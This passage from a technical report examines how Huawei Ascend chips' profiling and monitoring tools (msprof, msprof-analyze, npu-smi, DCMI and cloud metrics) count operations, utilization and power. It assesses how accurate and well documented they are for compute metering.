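These counts are probably closer to a raw reading than cube_fops. But they can't be converted into operations, because the manual doesn't specify how large a multiplication one instruction covers. The 4,096 × 4,096 × 5,120 multiplication takes about 21 million Cube steps, so the count would be about 21 million if each instruction covered one step and about 330,000 if each covered 64.

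The counts could still serve as a plausibility check. An operator with millions of floating-point Cube instructions can't be pure data movement, and a job that supposedly uses only 8-bit integers shouldn't run any such instructions. But msprof op isn't suited to checking a whole training job this way.

### Where the FLOPs for MFU come from

A separate tool, msprof-analyze, calculates model FLOPs utilization for PyTorch programs. Huawei's *operator_mfu* gives this formula:

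**MFU = FLOPs / (kernel duration × peak FLOP/s)**

A kernel is the piece of code that runs on the chip to carry out an operator. The duration comes from the device, but the FLOPs don't come from hardware counters. They come from the operator's inputs:

1. The user switches on the option `with_flops` in the profiler of torch_npu, the software that connects PyTorch to Ascend chips.
2. When the program calls an operator, the profiler works out the FLOPs from the shapes of the inputs and, for some operators, from details such as the attention mask. Then it lets the operator run.
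3. The profiler writes the result into the profiling data.
4. Afterwards, msprof-analyze finds the kernels that the operator launched and divides the FLOPs by the duration and the peak.

An ordinary multiplication of an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2 × M × K × N FLOPs. The example multiplication takes 172 billion. If it ran in 0.6 milliseconds on a 910B2, the actual speed would be 286 TFLOPS. Dividing that by the Cube-only peak of 354 TFLOPS would give an MFU of 0.81.

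Padding doesn't change the FLOPs, because the formula uses the true dimensions. For a matrix times a single vector, M is 1 no matter how many rows of the tile the Cube unit fills with zeros. If cube_fops turns out to include padding, dividing it by these FLOPs would show how much of the Cube unit's work was wasted.

Attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others, has a longer formula. The tool counts two matrix products:

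**FLOPs = 2 × score_elems × q_dim + 2 × score_elems × value_dim**

`score_elems` is the number of token pairs for which the model calculates a score, over all attention heads and all sequences in the batch. The other two terms are the lengths of the vectors that the products combine. One sequence of 4,096 tokens, with 32 heads and vectors of length 128, gives 537 million scores and 275 billion FLOP. Most language models let a token attend only to earlier tokens and itself, which roughly halves the number of scores. Huawei reduces the count according to the mask, so its result would be about 137 billion FLOP. The full formula would give twice as many for this part of the computation, and neither count would be wrong. A common metering standard would have to specify which convention to use.

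#### What the count leaves out

The tool has formulas for 15 operators, covering the usual matrix multiplications, several kinds of attention, and the grouped multiplications in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. Operators without a formula add nothing to the FLOP count, so a programmer who wrote all of a model's matrix multiplications as custom operators could run any amount of computation without it appearing in the MFU table.

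When an operator combines several steps, the tool counts only the matrix multiplication or the core attention computation. It ignores softmax, activation functions, dropout and conversions between number formats. In large language models these need far fewer operations than the matrix products, so the total should still be close. Because the Vector units do most of the ignored work, an MFU based on the tool's count is best calculated against a Cube-only peak. Huawei doesn't specify in its description whether the tool's peak includes the Vector units. For the 910B3, including them would raise the peak from 295 to 313 TFLOPS and lower the MFU by about 6%.

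#### Which peak the tool uses

msprof-analyze chooses the peak by chip and by the number format of the inputs. It takes the format from the first kernel that belongs to a FLOPs record. If it can't read the format, it assumes FP16. For an 8-bit operation that runs at twice the FP16 speed, this would double the MFU and could push it above 100%. A result above 100% at least makes the error visible, while an operation at 40% of the 8-bit peak would appear as a believable 80%. The FLOPs themselves don't change, so they are a safer basis for metering than the percentage.

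#### One kernel or a whole training run

MFU usually describes a whole training run, including the time that chips spend waiting or exchanging data. The operator_mfu tool calculates it for each kernel, so pauses between kernels don't affect the result. If kernels with an MFU of 60% run for half of a training step and the rest of the step has no countable FLOPs, the MFU of the whole step is 30%.

Adding up the FLOPs column could also count the same operations more than once. An operator may launch several kernels, and the tool calculates an MFU for each of them. It removes duplicate kernels, but Huawei doesn't explain how the tool divides one operator's FLOPs among several different kernels. If each kernel's row carries the full amount, the total will be too high. A smaller problem is that the table of kernels gives MFU as a ratio, such as 0.81, while the table of model parts gives a percentage.

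These FLOPs are still better documented than cube_fops for estimating the computation in a PyTorch job, since Huawei publishes the formulas and anyone can check them against the input shapes. Their weakness is that they come entirely from software on the owner's machine. The hardware records only that a kernel ran and how long it took.

### What each chip generation supports

The table follows the manuals and uses the matches between chips and product series from the first section.

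| Figure | 910 | 910B and 910C | 950PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Core utilization (sampled) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| mac_ratio and cube_utilization | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cube ratios for FP16 and INT8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| cube_fops in msprof | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| vector_fops in msprof | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vector busy ratio in sampled mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| cube_fops in msprof op | Not listed | Yes | Probably not |
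| Cube instruction counts in msprof op | Not listed | Yes | Probably |

In the default metric group, Huawei excludes the 910B and 910C from the sampled Vector ratio and therefore also from memory_bound. This matters because sampling is the mode best suited to continuous use. The manual doesn't exclude these chips from sampled vector_fops, so a user who wants to see Vector activity would apparently have to choose the ArithmeticUtilization group instead.

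Two manuals indicate that msprof provides cube_fops on the Atlas 350, the card with the 950PR chip. The msprof manual states that the card "supports only aic_cube_fops", where "only" refers to the prefix. On other products the field can exist for both Cube cores (aic) and Vector cores (aiv), but on the Atlas 350 it exists only for Cube cores. The manual for sampled data excludes the Atlas 350 from vector_fops but not from cube_fops.

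The manual for msprof op has three tables of arithmetic fields, one of which lacks cube_fops. That table doesn't name its product, but it probably covers the 950 generation. Huawei's *ArithmeticUtilization (Time Consumptions and Percentages of Cube and Vector Instructions)*, an older manual for CANN 8.5.0, has only two tables, one for Atlas A2 and A3 and the other for Atlas inference products, and both contain cube_fops. The table without cube_fops must therefore be a later addition. It also lacks the Vector ratios by number format and the Vector operation count, which the msprof manual excludes for the Atlas 350.

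The two manuals can both be right, since msprof and msprof op are different programs and don't have to print the same columns. But the table without cube_fops also replaces the Cube ratios for FP16 and INT8 with one ratio for all floating-point instructions and one for all integer instructions, which could explain the omission. The 950PR runs 8-bit formats at twice the speed of FP16 and 4-bit formats at four times the speed of FP16. If the counters behind this table don't separate the floating-point formats, the same number of cycles could correspond to three different numbers of operations, and no single constant would convert cycles to operations.

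This would also cast doubt on the cube_fops figure that msprof prints. If the "FP16" ratio on the Atlas 350 included every floating-point format, and msprof used the FP16 constant for all of them, cube_fops would be half the true number for 8-bit work and a quarter for 4-bit work. The manuals neither confirm nor rule this out. Huawei refers users to the result file for the final list of fields. Profiling one FP16 and one 8-bit multiplication on an Atlas 350 would show whether the cube_fops column exists and whether its numbers are right.

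## What does npu-smi report about a running device?

The basic command, `npu-smi info`, prints a summary of every Ascend device in a machine. It shows current readings, and neither npu-smi nor its underlying library appears to provide a running total of operations, energy or active time.

### A screen from a 950PR

Shan and Patel published a screen from their 950PR in October 2026, taken with version 25.7.rc1.6 of the tool.

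| Field | Reading | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| NPU ID | 0 | Number of the device in this machine |
| Name | Ascend950PR | Chip name, without the exact variant |
| Health | OK | General condition |
| Bus-Id | 0000:12:00.0 | Address at which the host reaches the device |
| Power(W) | 203.3 | Power draw |
| Temp(C) | 56 | Temperature |
| Hugepages-Usage(page) | 0 / 0 | Large memory pages, used and total |
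| NPU Util(%) | 0 | How busy the device is |
| Memory-Usage(MB) | 0 / 0 | Probably ordinary DDR memory, separate from HBM |
| HBM-Usage(MB) | 5242 / 131072 | High-bandwidth memory, used and total |
| Processes | None | Programs using the device, with their memory |

Neither a high power reading nor occupied memory proves that a chip is computing. One idle chip drew 203 watts and had 5 GB of memory in use with no process running.

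### Did the utilization figure change?

On older screens, the utilization column is headed AICore(%). Huawei's *Introduction to the npu-smi Command (for Versions 1.0.0-1.0.10)*, written for a card with the small Ascend 310 chip, defines it only as "AI core usage". An example from Huawei shows that version 23.0.5 still used the heading.

The new heading may have come with the new chip rather than with a new version of the tool. The older screen has separate numbers for the card and the chip, while the 950PR screen has a single device number. According to *Interface List*, the reference for Huawei's device-management library on the Atlas 350, Huawei merged the two numbers when it rebuilt the library for the Ascend 950.

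It is unclear whether the quantity behind the heading changed, because Huawei doesn't seem to have published a definition of NPU Util(%). Huawei Cloud uses similar names for two different quantities, so the name isn't enough to tell. It is replacing its older "NPU usage" metric with "AI Core usage", which suggests that the two measure the same thing, but its newer "overall NPU usage" also covers the Vector cores.

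The published screen doesn't show which definition applies, because an idle chip reads 0% under both. A better test would be to run a program that uses only the Vector cores. During the run, a CANN function that Huawei documents separately from npu-smi could query Cube, Vector and AI CPU usage. If NPU Util(%) rose with the Vector figure while Cube usage stayed at zero, the new percentage would include the Vector cores. Until someone runs this test, it isn't safe to compare records from older chips with those from the 950PR, since the same Vector-only job could appear as 0% on one and close to 100% on the other.

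### Detailed queries and watch mode

The command `npu-smi info -t` followed by a type gives more detail. Huawei lists 58 types in a manual for its smaller A2 devices, many of them for settings and security keys. The most relevant ones for monitoring are:

- `usages` gives separate percentages for the AI Cores, the AI CPU, the control CPU, memory capacity and memory bandwidth. In an example from the Ascend 310 manual, the four chips on one card have AI Core usages of 50, 0, 0 and 55%.
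- `power` and `temp` give the readings for each chip and, on some cards, for a microcontroller on the card.
- `board` identifies the hardware, with the serial number, the software and firmware versions and the number of chips.
- `ecc` counts memory errors, separately for single-bit and double-bit errors.

The fields npu-smi reports can differ between platforms and firmware versions, according to skills.sh, whose command list was checked on a 910B3 in March 2026.

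The meaning of "power" also varies. On the Ascend 310 card, the `power` query shows a "rated" power of 12.8 watts for each of four chips, or 51.2 watts in total, while the card's microcontroller reports 21.9 watts. If the microcontroller's figure covers the whole card, the 12.8 watts can't be a measurement. The main screen shows the same number as chip power, without the word "rated".

Watch mode repeats a query. With the following options, it adds a row every 10 seconds for the first chip of device 0:

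```
npu-smi info watch -i 0 -c 0 -d 10 -s ptaicmb
```

The last seven letters select power, temperature, AI Core usage, AI CPU usage, control CPU usage, memory and memory bandwidth.

The user chooses the delay between rows, but Huawei's description of watch mode doesn't state how often the chip refreshes the values or over what window it averages them. A short delay could print the same value several times before it is refreshed. The best hint of an averaging window is the name of a function, `dcmiv2_get_device_multi_utilization_rate_period`, which Huawei's cluster software tries first on the newest chips. The function is missing from the published list, and its name doesn't include the length of the period.

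How often a tool takes a reading is separate from the period each reading covers. Huawei's *NPU Status Monitoring Metric File*, part of a fault-diagnosis guide, recommends running npu-smi every 15 seconds during a job. Cloud Eye, a Huawei Cloud monitoring service, samples once per minute. If each value were an average over one second, Cloud Eye's readings would cover 24 minutes of a 24-hour day.

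### How a reading gets from the chip to the cloud

A reading passes through several layers of software:

1. Firmware on the chip collects the value, for example from a temperature sensor.
2. The driver on the host obtains it from the device.
3. DSMI, the Device System Manage Interface, makes it available to other software on the host.
4. DCMI, the DaVinci Card Management Interface, passes it on to management tools. This is the library that Huawei rebuilt for the 950.
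5. npu-smi prints it, or a monitoring program stores it.

CANN's *driver* (2025), the published driver code, implements steps 2 to 4. A Huawei tutorial shows how these steps fit together by adding a query for how a device connects to its host. The DCMI function checks the request and calls a DSMI function, which calls the driver and returns the result. Users can modify this code and install their own version, while Huawei supplies the firmware as a separate package.

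Most operators of large clusters would collect NPU readings automatically rather than check npu-smi on each machine. Huawei's *NPU Exporter* describes a program that runs on each server, collects chip and network data from the driver, and supplies it to Prometheus and Telegraf, two widely used monitoring systems. On Huawei Cloud, it uploads readings from DCMI and a separate network tool to the cloud's own monitoring system, according to Huawei Cloud's *Comprehensive Monitoring of NPU Metrics* (2025).

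The exporter can collect 73 metrics. According to Huawei Cloud's *NPU Metrics*, the common metrics include a unique chip ID, `vdie_id`, so a reading can still be traced to its chip after the card moves to another server.

Prometheus distinguishes counters, which only rise until they reset, from gauges, which can go up and down. The sample output in Huawei's *Prometheus Metrics API* shows a gauge. The sample's timestamps are up to 2.5 seconds apart, so the readings for a server's chips don't all come from the same instant.

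The data can also have gaps. The exporter leaves out a reading if the query fails or the device doesn't support it, according to the Chinese version of the same Huawei reference. An administrator also has to stop the exporter to upgrade the driver. Software that adds up readings should not treat these gaps as idle time.

### The cloud metrics

Huawei Cloud customers can find the same readings under three sets of names. AOM, a monitoring service, receives data from ModelArts, Huawei's platform for AI jobs. Cloud Eye monitors individual servers.

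| Reading | AOM, per server | Cloud Eye | NPU Exporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Core usage | `ma_node_npu_ai_core_util` | `npu_util_rate_ai_core` | `npu_chip_info_utilization` |
| Vector Core usage | `ma_node_npu_vector_core_util` | `npu_util_rate_vector_core` | `npu_chip_info_vector_utilization` |
| Overall NPU usage | `ma_node_npu_general_util` | `npu_util_rate_general` | Not among the common metrics |
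| Power | `ma_node_npu_ai_core_power_usage_watts` | `npu_power` | `npu_chip_info_power` |
| AI Core clock | `ma_node_npu_ai_core_frequency_hertz` | `npu_freq_ai_core` | `npu_chip_info_aicore_current_freq` |

Huawei Cloud's *Viewing Lite Cluster Metrics on AOM* defines AI Core usage as the "ratio of busy to idle cube operators" on the chip. This can't be literally true, because a chip that was busy for 45 minutes and idle for 15 would have a usage of 300%, and the maximum is 100%. The Chinese page, Huawei Cloud's *在AOM控制台查看ModelArts所有监控指标*, has the same wording, so this isn't a translation error. Huawei Cloud probably means the share of time in which the Cube cores were running an operator, but it could also mean the share in which the Cube unit itself was multiplying. msprof reports these two in separate fields.

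Vector Core usage has a matching definition for vector operators. Overall NPU usage "covers both AI Cores and Vector Cores" and requires driver version 24.1.RC2 or later. Huawei Cloud doesn't publish the formula for combining them, which can make a large difference. Suppose the Cube cores are busy for 60% of the time and the Vector cores for 30%:

- If the overall figure is the share of time in which either type was busy, it lies between 60%, when all the Vector work overlaps with Cube work, and 90%, when the two take turns.
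- If it is a plain average of the two percentages, it is 45%.
- If it is an average over all cores, it is 40%, because these chips have two Vector cores for each Cube core.

The power metric also depends on the chip. AOM reports the power of the processor alone for the chips that Huawei Cloud calls snt9 and snt3, but the power of the whole card for the snt3P.

Huawei Cloud's *Using Cloud Eye to Monitor NPU Resources of Lite Server* warns that some NPU data may be missing during a stress test with Huawei's ascend-dmi tool. The data collection program also shuts down if it uses too much of the server's resources.

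### Who can run the commands?

The rules depend on the product and the command. Huawei gives these for the Ascend 310 card:

| Query | On a physical machine | In a container or virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Main screen, `usages`, `watch` | No restriction stated | No restriction stated |
| `temp`, `power`, `health` | No restriction stated | No readings from the card's microcontroller |
| List of devices | No restriction stated | No product name or serial number |
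| `common` (a short summary) | No restriction stated | Not available |
| `board`, for a whole card | Root only | Not available |

"Root" is the Linux administrator account. A virtual machine also needs a suitable version of the NPU software, and even then only some commands work.

The newer A2 manual has a separate access table for each command. According to the table for the help command, root and ordinary users in a designated group can run it on a physical machine, and root can run it in a container. Access from a virtual machine depends on the product.

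A container can use npu-smi only if it has access to the host's devices, the DCMI library and the npu-smi program, as in an example from Huawei. Shan and Patel's screen probably comes from such a container, since its host name looks like one that Docker generates for containers. If so, the main screen also works in a container on the 950PR.

Someone who rents part of a machine may therefore see how busy a chip is without being able to identify it. When one chip is split among several users, the `board` query also can't return the board ID, according to Huawei's *Atlas Center Training Server 23.0.3 (and Later) npu-smi Command Reference* (2024).

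### Is there a lifetime total?

A chip could in principle keep a running total of its work since it left the factory. The DCMI functions for the Atlas 350 include queries for utilization, power, clock frequency and memory errors, but none has a name that refers to total operations, energy or active time. The closest is `dcmiv2_get_computing_power_info`, but Huawei uses "computing power" elsewhere for the capacity that it divides among users, so this function probably reports the chip's capacity rather than its past work. A function with a general name, such as `dcmiv2_get_device_info`, could still return a running total.

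The 58 query types in the A2 manual don't include an obvious total either. The most useful would be `first-power-on-date`, if it also works on training chips, because it would set an upper limit on the chip's past work. The Cube units of a 910B3 first switched on a year ago can have performed at most 9.3 × 10^21 FP16 operations (295 TFLOPS for 31.5 million seconds). The limit would be the same if the chip had been idle all year.

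Huawei does keep a lifetime count of errors in a chip's high-bandwidth memory, which Cloud Eye reports next to the current count. Some part of the system therefore already preserves a count for years, so a lifetime total of Cube cycles may not require a fundamentally new mechanism. That total would need protection against resets, though. DCMI has a function that clears memory-error statistics, and it is unclear from the function's name whether it also clears the lifetime count.

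An operator can calculate total energy use by multiplying each power reading by the time until the next one and adding the results. For the idle 950PR, the total would be 4.9 kilowatt-hours per day, even though the device does no computation.

### Why adding up percentages doesn't count operations

The same method works for utilization, but it produces busy time. Suppose Cloud Eye records the AI Core usage of a 910B3 every minute for a day and the average is 60%. Assuming that the readings represent the whole day and that "busy" means a Cube core had an operator to run, the cores were busy for 14.4 hours. Turning this busy time into operations requires four more factors, namely the clock frequency, the number of Cube cores, the operations per cycle and the efficiency:

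**operations = sum of (usage × clock × 60 seconds) × Cube cores × operations per cycle × efficiency**

Here the efficiency is the share of busy cycles in which the Cube unit completes a full tile. The monitoring data contain the usage and the clock frequency, and the number of cores is known once someone has identified the chip. But they include neither the number format, which determines the operations per cycle, nor the efficiency. With 20 cores at 1.8 GHz, the same readings fit all of these days:

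| What the cores did while busy | Cube operations in the day |
|---|---|
| 8-bit multiplication at full speed | 3.1 × 10^19 |
| FP16 multiplication at full speed | 1.5 × 10^19 |
| FP16 multiplication, with the Cube unit active for 40% of the busy time | 6.1 × 10^18 |
| Only moving data | 0 |

Sampling every second instead of every minute would measure the 14.4 hours more precisely, but all four rows would remain possible. Narrowing them down requires information about the work itself, such as msprof's Cube ratios by number format or the shapes of the matrices.

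## How accurate are the readings, and what do they miss?

Nobody seems to have published a test showing that the counters in Ascend chips are very accurate, though they may be. The public evidence consists of Huawei's warnings about msprof and a few studies that use the tool without testing it. Many of the known errors arise after counting, when software converts cycles into times or sorts operators into tables.

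### When the clock changes

msprof converts clock cycles into microseconds by dividing them by a clock frequency. If the chip really ran at another frequency, the time is wrong. Huawei's *op_summary (Operator Details)* therefore advises against relying on `aicore_time` when the AI Core frequency changes, for example because someone adjusts it by hand or because power draw exceeds a threshold. The clock can also slow down when the chip gets too hot or has no work, according to Huawei.

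The error can be large. Suppose an FP16 operator keeps all 20 Cube units of a 910B3 working for 18 million cycles each, but the chip has slowed down from 1.8 to 1.5 GHz:

| Quantity | Calculated with 1.8 GHz | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 ms | 12 ms |
| Operations | 2.95 trillion | 2.95 trillion |
| Speed | 295 TFLOPS | 246 TFLOPS |

The calculated time is 17% too short and the calculated speed 20% too high. The number of operations is still right, because it depends only on the cycles. A compute meter should therefore add up cycles. If it multiplied the 12 milliseconds of busy time by the peak speed instead, it would get 3.54 trillion operations, which is 20% too many. `cube_utilization` would be too low, at 83%, although every core had work the whole time.

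On the 910B and 910C, users can look for clock changes in the timeline's "AI Core Freq" track. Huawei's *msprof (Timeline Report)* doesn't list the first-generation training chips or the Atlas 350 for this track, but the op_summary manual refers Atlas 350 users to that track.

The software also detects a clock change up to 1 millisecond late. In a 12-millisecond operator, this delay shifts the recorded time by less than 2%. But the example multiplication from the first section takes about half a millisecond, so all of it can fall within the delay, making its recorded time wrong by the full 17%. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) reports that Ascend chips can switch frequency within 1 millisecond, so a brief dip could begin and end before the software detects it. Over a long job these errors should partly cancel out, because a falling clock makes the recorded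 times too short and a rising clock makes them too long.

A wrong core count distorts `cube_utilization` in a similar way. *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin et al., 2026), a study of communication between 910C chips, lists 24 AI Cores on each of the chip's two dies, while *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang et al., 2026) lists 25. Dividing by 25 on a die with 24 active cores makes the result 4% too low. Huawei's documents have listed both 50 and 24 cores for the 910C, probably because one number is for the whole chip and the other is for a single die.

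### Host and device clocks

The host and the chip have separate clocks, so msprof has to convert the chip's clock ticks and align them with the host's time to show both on one timeline. Huawei warns of errors in both steps. These errors can leave the timeline without a line connecting an operator to the call that launched it.

Huawei does not say how large these errors are. If the measured frequency were off by 10 parts per million, a figure made up for illustration, the two timelines would drift apart by 0.6 milliseconds every minute, which is longer than the example multiplication takes. The cycle counts would stay correct, but it would be harder to tell which program had caused them.

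### Missing values and meaningless zeros

When an operator runs for a very long time, its metrics can become inaccurate, and msprof replaces them with "N/A". Huawei doesn't explain the cause or give a time limit. The cause may be a counter overflow. A 32-bit counter that counts each cycle of a 1.8 GHz clock returns to zero after 2.4 seconds.

Such gaps can make a meter undercount by a large amount, because they affect the longest operators. A 910B3 running at its Cube peak for 3 seconds performs about 885 trillion operations, the equivalent of 5,150 example multiplications. A script that treats "N/A" as zero would count none of these operations.

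Other fields contain a value that looks like a measurement but isn't one:

| Field | Where | Fixed value | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic on the SIO link | 910B | 0 | SIO connects the two dies of a 910C |
| Read and write speeds of the L0 buffers | Vector cores | 0 | These buffers belong to the Cube core |
| Latency of certain outgoing PCIe transfers | All chips with this field | 0 | msprof measures only the incoming direction |
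| `relay`, for rerouted communication | 910B | "no" | The field has no meaning on this chip |

None of these zeros would affect a count of Cube operations, but a reader needs the manual to tell whether a zero means that nothing happened or that nothing was measured. The separate file for the L2 cache leaves out the first operator on the 910B and 910C. On the first-generation chips it includes the first operator, but Huawei advises users to ignore the rates given for it.

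### Work recorded in another place

Matrix multiplications don't always appear under the name MatMul. On the 910B and 910C, the Ascend software converts some of them into "MIX" operators, which can use Cube and Vector cores together. msprof then lists their type as MIX_AIC instead of AI_CORE, and the number of MatMul operators in its table falls. A script that selects rows by MatMul or AI_CORE would miss the converted ones, even if their Cube cycles are in the table.

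The conversion applies if a matrix's inner axis is longer than 1,000, the theoretical Cube time exceeds 50 microseconds and the inner axis is not aligned to 516 bytes. Both versions of the manual give 516, but this could be a misprint for 512, a far more common size in computing. The rows of the two matrices in the example multiplication take up 8,192 and 10,240 bytes, which are multiples of 512 but not of 516. The software would therefore convert the example under the published rule, but not if the correct figure is 512.

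Operators that combine multiplication with communication also have their own names, such as AllgatherMatmul. msprof can produce a file that lists the original operators inside each fused one, but not for PyTorch programs.

In sampled mode on the 910B and 910C, the main file lacks the Vector busy ratio, but a separate file for the Vector cores, `ai_vector_core_utilization`, contains it.

A Cube-only count misses at most 6% of the compute on a 910B3 running at full speed, which is the Vector units' share of the peak, but it misses all of the compute in a job that runs entirely on the Vector cores. The multiplication that Shurygin and Frolov moved to the Vector units takes about 8.3 million FLOP per token.

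Busy Vector cores aren't always calculating, either. Communication programs mainly run on them, and Hu and colleagues needed 24 of the 48 Vector cores on a 910C die to reach 95% of the peak bandwidth between chips. When they had a separate copying engine move the data instead, the cores were occupied over 95% less and the transfers were about 9% slower. Almost the same communication can therefore look like heavy Vector use or hardly any.

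msprof records how long each operator runs on the AI CPU and can also collect that processor's events, but the AI Core counters don't cover this work. The AI CPU is slow enough that the arithmetic missing from those counters is small in most AI jobs.

### Work that leaves no record

msprof can't recover anything that ran while it was off. Even at the edges of a recording, the results can be odd. If a program reserves memory before the recording starts and releases it afterwards, the memory table shows a negative size and no operator name. The timeline also leaves out work between iterations. In a training job, that could include tests of the half-trained model, which use the same chips.

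msprof misses data in some configurations. Huawei warns that in one setup for inference programs, four options for system data return only readings from the task scheduler's CPU. The same options work if msprof runs without a program. Huawei also says that msprof lacks some functions, such as recording the host's disk activity, when users share a first-generation chip through virtual instances.

Sampling too fast can also lose data. *Fake Runs, Real Fixes* (2025) explains that hardware counters generally have small buffers, which limits how fine-grained their records can be. At the fastest setting of `--instr-profiling`, one sample per 300 cycles, each core of a 1.8 GHz chip produces 6 million samples per second. If each sample took 16 bytes, 20 cores would produce 1.9 gigabytes per second, and samples would be lost whenever the host failed to empty the buffers in time. The ordinary counters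 are much less likely to lose samples this way, because msprof samples them at most 100 times per second.

### What independent researchers have checked

Several studies combine Ascend timings with a known amount of work, but none of them tests the hardware counters.

*AscSpMM* (2026) studies the multiplication of mostly-zero matrices on a 910B3. It calculates speed by dividing the number of operations on non-zero entries by the running time from msprof. This is a sensible way to compare programs, but any error in msprof's time makes the calculated speed wrong too.

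Xue and colleagues' SGEMM-cube reached 65.3 TFLOPS on a 910A. It replaces each 32-bit matrix multiplication with three 16-bit ones, so the Cube units performed about 196 trillion operations per second. This program would be a good test of msprof, because a correct hardware count should be three times the count based on the original 32-bit multiplication.

*ForgeTrain* (2026) recalculates the operation counts behind MFU instead of relying on those reported by the Ascend training software. The formula it uses had first reproduced an earlier result for an Nvidia H100 exactly, at 3.207 billion FLOP per token. This confirms how much computation the model needed, but it doesn't verify what the chip recorded.

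Shurygin and Frolov come closest to comparing two measuring tools. In a simulator, their change improved performance by 17% on the Cube unit and 19% on the Vector unit. On a real 910B, they measured a 20% gain, averaged over 100 runs of 100 iterations each, excluding the first iteration of every run. The similar results are some evidence that the simulator is accurate. But the instruction counts came only from the simulator, and no measurement on the real chip confirmed them.

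Theoretical limits can at least help identify impossible readings. Loading a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 32-bit numbers takes 37.28 microseconds at 1.8 TB/s, according to Triton-Ascend. If msprof showed 30 microseconds, either the time would be wrong or part of the data would have come from a cache.

### What StrataCL's profiler adds

Hu and colleagues, who include several Huawei employees, found existing profilers insufficient because they needed to see what happened inside a communication kernel, such as how long each core waited for the others. MindStudio and Nvidia's Nsight Systems mainly show when each kernel starts and ends.

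They built their own profiler, which works in three steps:

1. It inserts small probes at the boundaries between stages of the kernel, either in the source code or automatically in the compiled program.
2. When a core reaches a probe, it reads its own cycle counter and writes the value to its own part of a buffer in the host's memory.
3. The profiler turns these records into a timeline for each core.

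Profiling showed that the completion times of the fastest and slowest cores differed by about 43%. After the researchers divided the work more evenly, the difference was within 5%. A single duration for the whole kernel would hide this imbalance.

The description of the profiler doesn't compare its timings with MindStudio's, so it gives no error rate for msprof. It does show that a program can read a cycle counter on the core itself, and those readings could be used to check msprof's timings.

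### Ascend DMI as a known load

Ascend DMI is Huawei's tool for testing and diagnosing NPUs. One of its tests multiplies matrices a fixed number of times and calculates the speed from the amount of work and the time it took. Huawei Cloud's *Periodic Stress Test on Lite Server Supernodes* (2025) gives this example:

```
ascend-dmi -f -t int8 -d 7 -et 60 -q
```

The command runs 6 million 8-bit multiplications on each AI Core of device 7. Users can also choose FP16, BF16, FP32 or HF32. The output contains the number of multiplications, the duration, the speed in TFLOPS and the power draw.

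This output also shows the number of cores, because the tool multiplies the count per core by the number of AI Cores. A printed total of 120 million would mean 20 cores. The total, duration and throughput together give the size of the matrices. If the test took 1,798 milliseconds at 280 TFLOPS (invented numbers), each multiplication would require about 4.2 million FLOP, which is consistent with two 128 × 128 matrices.

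Someone could calibrate msprof by running this test in each format while collecting `cube_fops`, then comparing the two totals. But the speed DMI reports depends on its assumption about the amount of work, so an error in that assumption would affect the comparison. A custom program with published source code would be a better reference.

Huawei Cloud offers the test for only one type of supernode and requires users to stop all other services first. It also warns that results may be inaccurate if several processes test the same device. Before trusting a comparison, one would have to check that msprof doesn't disturb the test, for instance by running DMI with and without msprof.

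A second DMI test puts the device under load for between one minute and a week and prints power, AI Core usage and clock frequency every few seconds. This would be a convenient way to check npu-smi, preferably alongside an external power meter. Built-in sensors often return only averages and update slowly, so they are most likely to be accurate under a long, steady load. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that researchers have studied the power sensors in Nvidia's chips widely and those in AMD's much less. No comparable study of Ascend seems to exist.

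### The missing experiment

*Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (2026) provides a good model for checking the accuracy of hardware counters. It tested Nvidia's H20 chip with a program that gave each processor block a different amount of work and had the block record its own active cycles. The counters differed from these records by at most 0.2%, with a median error of 0.0%.

Ascend's readings may not be as accurate. *ARM SVE Unleashed* (2025) found some counters on Nvidia's Grace processor too unstable or inaccurate to use, including one for vector instructions.

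An equivalent experiment on a 910B3 could go like this:

1. Write an operator in which the first core performs 1 million full Cube steps in FP16, the second core 2 million, and so on up to 20 million. The total is 210 million steps, or 1.72 trillion FLOP.
2. Have each core read its cycle counter before and after the work.
3. Run the operator with msprof op and compare its cycles for each core with the core's own readings. Then run it with msprof and compare `cube_fops` with 1.72 trillion.
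4. Double the number of steps several times. *CARM Tool* (2026) uses a similar method, comparing counter readings with expected instruction counts as a loop grows longer. The Cube count should double each time, while any fixed overhead should stay the same.
5. Repeat the test in other number formats, with partly filled tiles, and with operators that use the Vector cores.
6. Lower the clock frequency and run it again. The time should increase, but the Cube cycles should not.

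For compute metering, the most important part would be a final run in sampled mode lasting several hours. The samples should add up to the known total. If their sum were 5% short at 100 samples per second but correct at 10, the sampling would be losing data. If it were short at every rate, the more likely cause would be the counters or how msprof processes them.

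## How well is all this documented, and how much of it only in Chinese?

Huawei publishes an English msprof manual for a recent version, CANN 9.0.0, that covers every generation of training chip, so the common complaint that most Ascend documentation is in Chinese is out of date for msprof. The English manuals for npu-smi and DCMI have larger gaps. The most important omission is a list of the events that the AI Core counters can count, which seems to be missing from the Chinese documentation too.

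### Chinese and English manuals

Huawei has documented the profiler in English since at least MindStudio 6.0.0, when *AI Core Metrics View* explained cycle counts and Cube ratios. But the English manuals used to lag behind the chips. Huawei's Chinese msprof manual for CANN 7.0.0 includes the Atlas A2 training products. *Collecting AI Job Runtime Profile Data*, the English manual for the later CANN 8.0.0, lists only older inference products and the first-generation training products in its entry on metric groups. An English reader with a 910B could have concluded that msprof didn't support the chip's counters.

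| Tool | Version of the manual | Language | Training hardware covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| msprof | CANN 7.0.0 | Chinese | First generation, Atlas A2 |
| msprof | CANN 8.0.0 | English | First generation |
| msprof | MindStudio 8.3.0 | English | First generation, Atlas A2, Atlas A3 |
| msprof | CANN 9.0.0 | English | First generation, Atlas A2, Atlas A3, Atlas 350 |
| npu-smi | 1.0.7 to 1.0.10 | English | Atlas 800 (model 9000) |
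| npu-smi | 23.0.3 and later | English | Atlas 800 (models 9000 and 9010), 900T and 900 |
| npu-smi | 25.2.0 | Chinese | None, only small A2 devices |
| DCMI | Ascend 950 edition | English | Atlas 350 |

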